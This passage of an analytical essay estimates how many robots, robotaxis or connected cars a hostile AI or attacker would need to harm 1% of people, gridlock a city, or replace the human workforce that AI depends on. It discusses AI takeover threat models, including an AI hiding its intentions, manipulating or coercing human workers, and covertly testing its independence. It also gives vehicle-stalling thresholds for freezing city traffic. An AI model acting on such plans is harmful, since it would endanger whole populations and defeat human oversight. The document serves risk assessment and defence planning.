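At 1%, a controller would still have to meet three of the study's four requirements: having the goal, having physical control of the machines, and hiding its intentions until it acted. It would hardly need to meet the fourth, operating without people, since a fleet could do its harm in hours on the fuel or charge it already had. This makes the lower threshold easier to reach, as does the smaller number of victims.

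The closest earlier calculation is in Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, from about 2018. He assumed that a single-use drone can kill at most one person, so killing a population he rounded up to 10 billion would take at least 10 billion drones. This is the threshold formula with r, m and h all equal to 1. Turchin called the model oversimplified because it left out defences. He concluded that drone swarms alone were unlikely to become an existential risk, though they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

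He also thought that manufacturers might be able to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. Denain and Rivière's count for 2025 is about 16 million drones of all kinds, at most a thousandth of that number.

### Uneven harm and several fleets at once

A city can have far more driverless cars per person than the national or world average. Two-thirds of Waymo's cars, for example, are in three metropolitan regions. In a hypothetical city of 5 million people with 1,200 robotaxis, harming 1% of the population, or 50,000 people, would require each car to harm about 42 people, even if every car were reached and moving. With 50,000 robotaxis, one person per car would be enough. Harm could therefore reach 1% of a city's population while staying well below 1% of the country's.

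Harm could also come from several fleets together, in which case their contributions add up:

people harmed = N₁ × r₁ × m₁ × h₁ + N₂ × r₂ × m₂ × h₂ + …

The highest forecasts for 2035 are for 6 million robotaxis, 13 million humanoid robots and about 1 million driverless trucks, about 20 million machines in total. With the example inputs, these machines would harm 2 million people, or 0.02% of the world's population. Adding 150 million private self-driving cars raises the total to 17 million people, or 0.2%. That would be a catastrophe without modern precedent for machines of this kind, but it is about a fifth of the 1% mark. The 17 million figure assumes that one controller could reach half of every fleet at once.

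Simple addition may understate the harm if machines and infrastructure fail together. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which players advised an American president during an attack by uncontrolled AI agents. The AI controlled water and power systems as well as robots and drones. In such a crisis, many deaths might come from the loss of services. The formula omits these deaths, as well as the effects of blocked roads and of a workforce that depends on robots.

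The players wanted a plan for finding compromised machines, tracking them and shutting them down, and they thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. Faster shutdown would lower h directly, so it would help at any fleet size. The exercise is evidence of what experienced people felt they lacked, but not of how likely such an attack is, because the designers wrote the attack into the scenario.

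A small number of machines could also cause great harm through military escalation. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke examine barriers to catastrophic use of drone swarms, and separately outline six ways AI in and around nuclear forces could increase the risk of nuclear war. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* takes a stronger position on the drones themselves, calling some autonomous weapons "scalable weapons of mass destruction" and arguing that they make wider wars more likely. "Scalable" fits the formula, since N can grow with a factory's output. But if a drone attack led to a nuclear exchange, the number of deaths would depend on the warheads and hardly at all on the number of drones.

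In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, its reply to Vermeer, the Existential Risk Observatory objects to counting deaths this way. It argues that an AI could take power without killing most people, and could then take as long as it needed to cause extinction. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population.

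Worldwide, 0.01% of the population is 830,000 people. With the example inputs, harming that many would take 8.3 million machines, not far above the 6 million robotaxis Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2035. If the Observatory is right, a fleet a hundredth of the size needed for population-scale harm could be dangerous.

The Rotterdam figure is weak support for such a low threshold, though. The German army had already invaded the Netherlands and was threatening to bomb another city, so the Dutch commanders were responding to much more than the deaths in Rotterdam. A commenter also pointed out that the reply changes the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. The general point still holds, because governments have often given in long before losing 1% of their people. But the attacker usually had soldiers who could occupy the country afterwards, which a fleet of robotaxis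 could not do.

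## Harm through blocked roads and through the replacement of human workers

The direct-harm formula counts only the people a machine injures by moving. Machines can also do harm by blocking traffic, or by doing work for which an AI would otherwise need people. Blocking a city's streets might take tens of thousands of cars, far fewer than direct harm on a population scale. But the blockage would probably have to last for weeks or months to kill 1% of the people it affected. Replacing the workers that AI depends on would take millions of capable robots, perhaps tens of millions. These robots wouldn't need to hurt anyone. They matter because an AI that wiped out humanity would probably not last long without them.

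### How stalled cars break up a street network

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) modelled what would happen if someone suddenly disabled many connected cars in Manhattan. They first simulated how working cars get around stalled ones on a single multi-lane road. The road closes only when stalled cars block every lane or stand too close together for other cars to weave between them. From these simulations, they derived a formula for the chance that a road closes at a given density of stalled cars, and applied it to Manhattan's street map.

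The formula draws on percolation theory, which describes how well a network stays connected as its links open or close at random. On a street map, the links are the stretches of road between junctions. When only a few are blocked, drivers can take detours and nearly the whole map stays connected. As more close, fewer detours remain, and near a critical point the map suddenly splits into disconnected parts. On an infinite square grid, this happens when half the links are closed.

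Wide roads stay open longest. If each lane of a street has a 70% chance of being blocked, independently of the others, a one-lane street closes 70% of the time, a two-lane street 49% and a three-lane street 34%.

Vivek and colleagues put the threshold at about 13 stalled vehicles per kilometre of lane, or one every 77 metres. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019) gives the results as shares of the cars on the road. Stalling 20% of them at rush hour would freeze traffic, leaving drivers able to inch around a few blocks but not cross town. Stalling 10% at rush hour, or 20% in lighter daytime traffic, would be enough to stop emergency vehicles from getting through quickly.

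These figures fit together if rush hour puts about 65 cars on each kilometre of lane (13 / 0.2), and lighter traffic about half as many. The threshold for emergency vehicles would then be about 6.5 stalled cars per kilometre of lane. A hypothetical city with 2,000 kilometres of lanes would reach the two thresholds at:

emergency vehicles held up: 6.5 × 2,000 = 13,000 cars

traffic frozen: 13 × 2,000 = 26,000 cars

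Waymo hopes to have 20,000 robotaxis across all its cities by the end of 2027. For the next few years, only private cars will be numerous enough to stop traffic in a large city.

### Enough connected cars, but too many makers

The share of traffic that one controller could stall is the share of cars that are connected multiplied by the share of connected cars the controller can reach. In Georgia Tech's example, 40% of cars on the road are connected and hackers reach half of them, so they could stall 20% of traffic.

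Active connected cars make up 20% of the world's 1.7 billion cars, vans and trucks, or 28% of its roughly 1.2 billion cars alone.

| Group | Number | Share of vehicles in use |
|---|---|---|
| Active connected cars, end of 2025 | 338 million | 20–28% |
| Cars that accept over-the-air updates, end of 2025 | 100–200 million | 6–17% |
| Toyota's connected cars, end of 2024 | 29 million | about 2% |
| Active connected cars, 2030 forecast | 583 million | about 30% |

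In a city with the world's average mix of cars, someone would have to stall at least 70% of all connected cars to freeze traffic, and more than a third of them to delay ambulances. Toyota's cars would supply only a tenth of the stalled vehicles needed to freeze traffic. By 2030, freezing traffic would still require stalling about two-thirds of all connected cars.

Rich cities are more at risk than average. They have newer cars, and people tend to drive new cars more than old ones, so the connected share of rush-hour traffic can be well above the connected share of registered vehicles. If 60% of the cars on a city's roads were connected, reaching a third of them, or 20% of all cars, would be enough to block the roads. Few carmakers account for a third of a city's connected cars, but a supplier that serves several carmakers might.

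Cars normally install updates while parked, so a faulty update would mostly disable them in their owners' driveways. That would be a serious nuisance, but it wouldn't block the streets.

### Testing the study's assumptions

The study assumes that stalled cars are scattered at random. Real fleets are more clustered, since some makes are much more common in wealthy districts than in poor ones. Extra stalled cars on a street that is already blocked don't block any other streets, so clustering could leave other districts open while making the worst-hit ones harder to enter.

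Manhattan may cope better than other cities because its grid offers many routes to the same place. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, thinks Atlanta, Boston or Los Angeles could fare worse. He also points out that the model treats each road as either blocked or open and ignores the traffic that spills from closed roads onto the rest. The model also leaves out panic and people abandoning their cars. He expects including such effects would considerably lower the number of stalled cars needed.

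The study covers only the immediate aftermath, so it assumes that nobody clears the roads. This assumption affects any estimate of deaths more than the others do. In the hypothetical city, people would have to remove 13,000 of the 26,000 stalled cars before ambulances could get through, even slowly. If 200 towing crews each moved two cars an hour, that would take about 33 hours. If 1,000 groups of residents each pushed four cars an hour to the kerb, it would take a little over three hours, though locked wheels and electronic parking brakes would slow them down. Crews would start with the routes to hospitals, which need far less clearing than the whole city.

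The researchers stress that they are not cybersecurity experts and give no probability of such an attack. To protect against one, Vivek suggests dividing the networks that cars connect to, so that nobody can reach too many cars through any one network, and making sure that neighbouring cars can't fail together.

### How long a blockage would have to last

Gridlock across a city does not by itself amount to population-scale harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any means of recovery each need separate evidence. The Manhattan study provides evidence about how a traffic jam spreads, but it doesn't estimate deaths.

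A rough calculation gives a sense of the time needed. About 0.8% of the world's people die in an ordinary year, or 0.015% a week. If a blockage multiplied the death rate by k, the extra deaths would reach 1% of the population after:

weeks = 1% / (0.015% × (k − 1))

This would take 67 weeks if the death rate doubled, 17 weeks if it rose fivefold, and about seven weeks if it rose tenfold. So a blockage that people clear within days would fall far short of that threshold, even if it killed many patients who could not reach a hospital.

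Deaths would rise most among people who depend on regular treatment. More than half a million Americans are on dialysis, and most would die within a couple of weeks without it. Around 2 million have type 1 diabetes and need insulin to live, though many keep a few weeks' supply at home. Together these groups make up about 0.7% of the American population, so completely losing both treatments nationwide for a few months could bring the death toll close to 1% of the population before anyone starved. But causing such a loss would take much more than blocked roads, because a courier on a bicycle can carry insulin for hundreds of patients, and dialysis patients can often be moved on foot for part of the way.

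Food would run short more slowly. City shops typically hold a few days' supply, households have some more, and healthy adults can survive for weeks without eating. Lorries could still reach the edge of a blocked city if the roads outside it were open. Most water arrives by pipe, but the plants that treat it need staff and chemicals.

The longer-lasting danger is the loss of the vehicles. A country could cope without a fifth of its cars once they had been pushed aside, but permanent damage to most of its lorries would threaten deliveries long after the roads were clear. The most important unknown number is k, because it depends on how quickly people improvise. Evidence from sieges, strikes and disasters would help to estimate k if researchers could separate the effects of lost transport from those of violence and power cuts.

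### An AI that would lose its own workforce

An AI might also need robots to replace the human workers who keep it running. The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI which killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants that supply its electricity and replace the parts that break. Its processors last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship and experience.

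Building data centres depends on people too. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes labour as a binding constraint on new centres, alongside chips and power. The work requires electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling-system technicians, and the main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade.

Forecasters can try to date the end of this dependence using a definition from Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that killed everyone before reaching this point would also destroy itself. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists the same ability among the things an AI would need to cause extinction.

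In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the AI uses an arms race with China as an excuse to get itself deployed widely and to have the United States build robots. It releases a biological weapon only "once a sufficient number of robots have been built". It needs the robots to keep industry going afterwards, so the number required doesn't depend on how many people each robot could injure.

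People who want to seize power are also restrained by their dependence on others. They need soldiers who obey and officials who turn up for work, and coups can fail when those people refuse. Robots able to do those jobs would remove that restraint, and replacing a ruler's guards would take far fewer robots than running a chip industry. Makers have already shipped more humanoid robots than many small countries have soldiers, though today's models couldn't do a soldier's job.

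### How many robots it would take

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee agreed in their Asterisk debate. They disagree about how far automation could reduce that number. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, of which perhaps only thousands would have to be human. Lee thinks it would need many more people because the awkward jobs are scattered. His examples are working at a mine in Chile that has a resource the AI needs, and crawling under a building to connect a fibre-optic cable.

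These are guesses made in conversation. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and count the people and machines at each step. Her figure for today also seems to include office workers, whose jobs an AI wouldn't need a body to do.

The number of workers isn't the number of robots, because a robot can work longer hours:

robots = workers × (hours per worker / hours per robot) / relative speed

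The table assumes that a person works 40 hours a week and that a robot running nearly around the clock works 140. Relative speed is the robot's pace compared with a person's.

| Workers replaced | 140 hours, same speed | 140 hours, half speed | 40 hours, half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2.9 million | 5.7 million | 20 million |
| 30 million | 8.6 million | 17 million | 60 million |
| 90 million | 26 million | 51 million | 180 million |

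Even the smallest number is about 40 times today's 60,000 to 80,000 humanoids, and only a small minority of those do regular work. The 4 to 13 million that market forecasts imply for 2035 would be enough in some of the more favourable cases. But many of those robots would be working in shops and warehouses by then, and a robot that stacks shelves may be of little use in a power station.

Faster production would mean reaching the threshold sooner. If AI-run factories had built a fleet of 5 million by the end of 2030 and it doubled every year, there would be 20 million at the end of 2032 and 80 million at the end of 2034. Denain and Rivière also project that if humanoid output keeps growing at its present rate, about 75 million will be made in 2031. They call this much more speculative than their projections for other robots.

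The largest uncertainty is how much of the economy an AI would have to keep running. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an essay on GreaterWrong, argues that the robots' infrastructure would have to grow to roughly the size of the whole world economy. Denain and Rivière count billions of people who do physical work. Replacing 2 billion of them would take about 570 million robots, if each robot worked at a human pace for 140 hours a week. That is probably far more than bare survival would require, because machines don't need farms, schools, restaurants or hospitals. But chip factories, the main difficulty according to the essay, depend on suppliers in so many industries that the true number could be well above Cotra's.

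Replacing human workers would take unwritten knowledge as well as enough robots. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a very capable AI could learn much of the rest by trial and error.

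In another post, Planned Obsolescence distinguishes three stages of automation. At "adequacy", machines can barely keep an industry going without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people, and at "supremacy", it would work better without people. Cotra thinks AI research could pass all three within about five years. Extending this automation to the production of AI would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

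Cotra considers a self-sufficient AI population more likely than not by early 2036 and possible within five years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years, and gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. They differ so widely partly because Cotra also allows for a route that needs few ordinary robots. A superintelligent AI might design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, in which case counting humanoid robots would be almost useless for judging how close the threshold was.

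### Ways around the threshold

An AI's dependence on workers offers little protection against harm to 1% of people. If an AI killed 83 million people, 99% of the workforce would still be alive, and the power plants could keep running as long as people kept working. The replacement threshold limits an AI trying to kill or disable nearly everyone.

Even then, the AI could keep some people working for it. Cotra thinks it might manipulate or coerce them into building what it needs, perhaps in secret, and that it could take over the world while still relying on human labor. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a society of people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. He thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

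AI Impacts answers that the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant specialists, who are spread across countries and hold different political views. Persuading them all would be much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. This is a good reply while the AI would need millions of workers. It weakens as automation spreads, because an AI that needed only a few hundred people could rely on a handful of willing helpers and some threats. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes the related point that dependence on human-controlled resources can fall in stages. Its example is a machine settlement on Mars that could start with supplies from Earth and gradually make more of its own parts.

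The AI might also manage with far fewer robots than the table suggests, at least at first. It wouldn't have to make new chips right away, since existing ones last for years and it could take spares from abandoned data centres. With no human customers to supply, it would need to generate much less electricity, and solar panels could provide some of that without a national grid. A small group of robots might then have years to build more. The first weeks would be the most dangerous for the AI, because much of the grid could fail quickly without staff, and a data centre needs constant small repairs that are still hard for robots. A commenter on the AI Impacts article complained that it overstates such obstacles by ignoring obvious partial solutions.

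A cautious AI would want to test its independence beforehand, and people could notice the tests. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to detect an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid than one lying about its goals. But companies may build these systems openly because they are profitable, and a fully automated chip factory would look the same whether or not the AI running it intended to do without people.

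An AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts considers this less likely for the kind of AI that people fear most, since an AI with long-term goals would usually have to survive to pursue them, and one without such goals would have less reason to seek power. But it acknowledges that some people commit murder-suicide, and an AI could have a goal that a single destructive act would achieve. An AI could also wrongly believe that it was ready to live without people. In either case, the AI would not survive a shortage of robots, but the shortage would not protect people from it.
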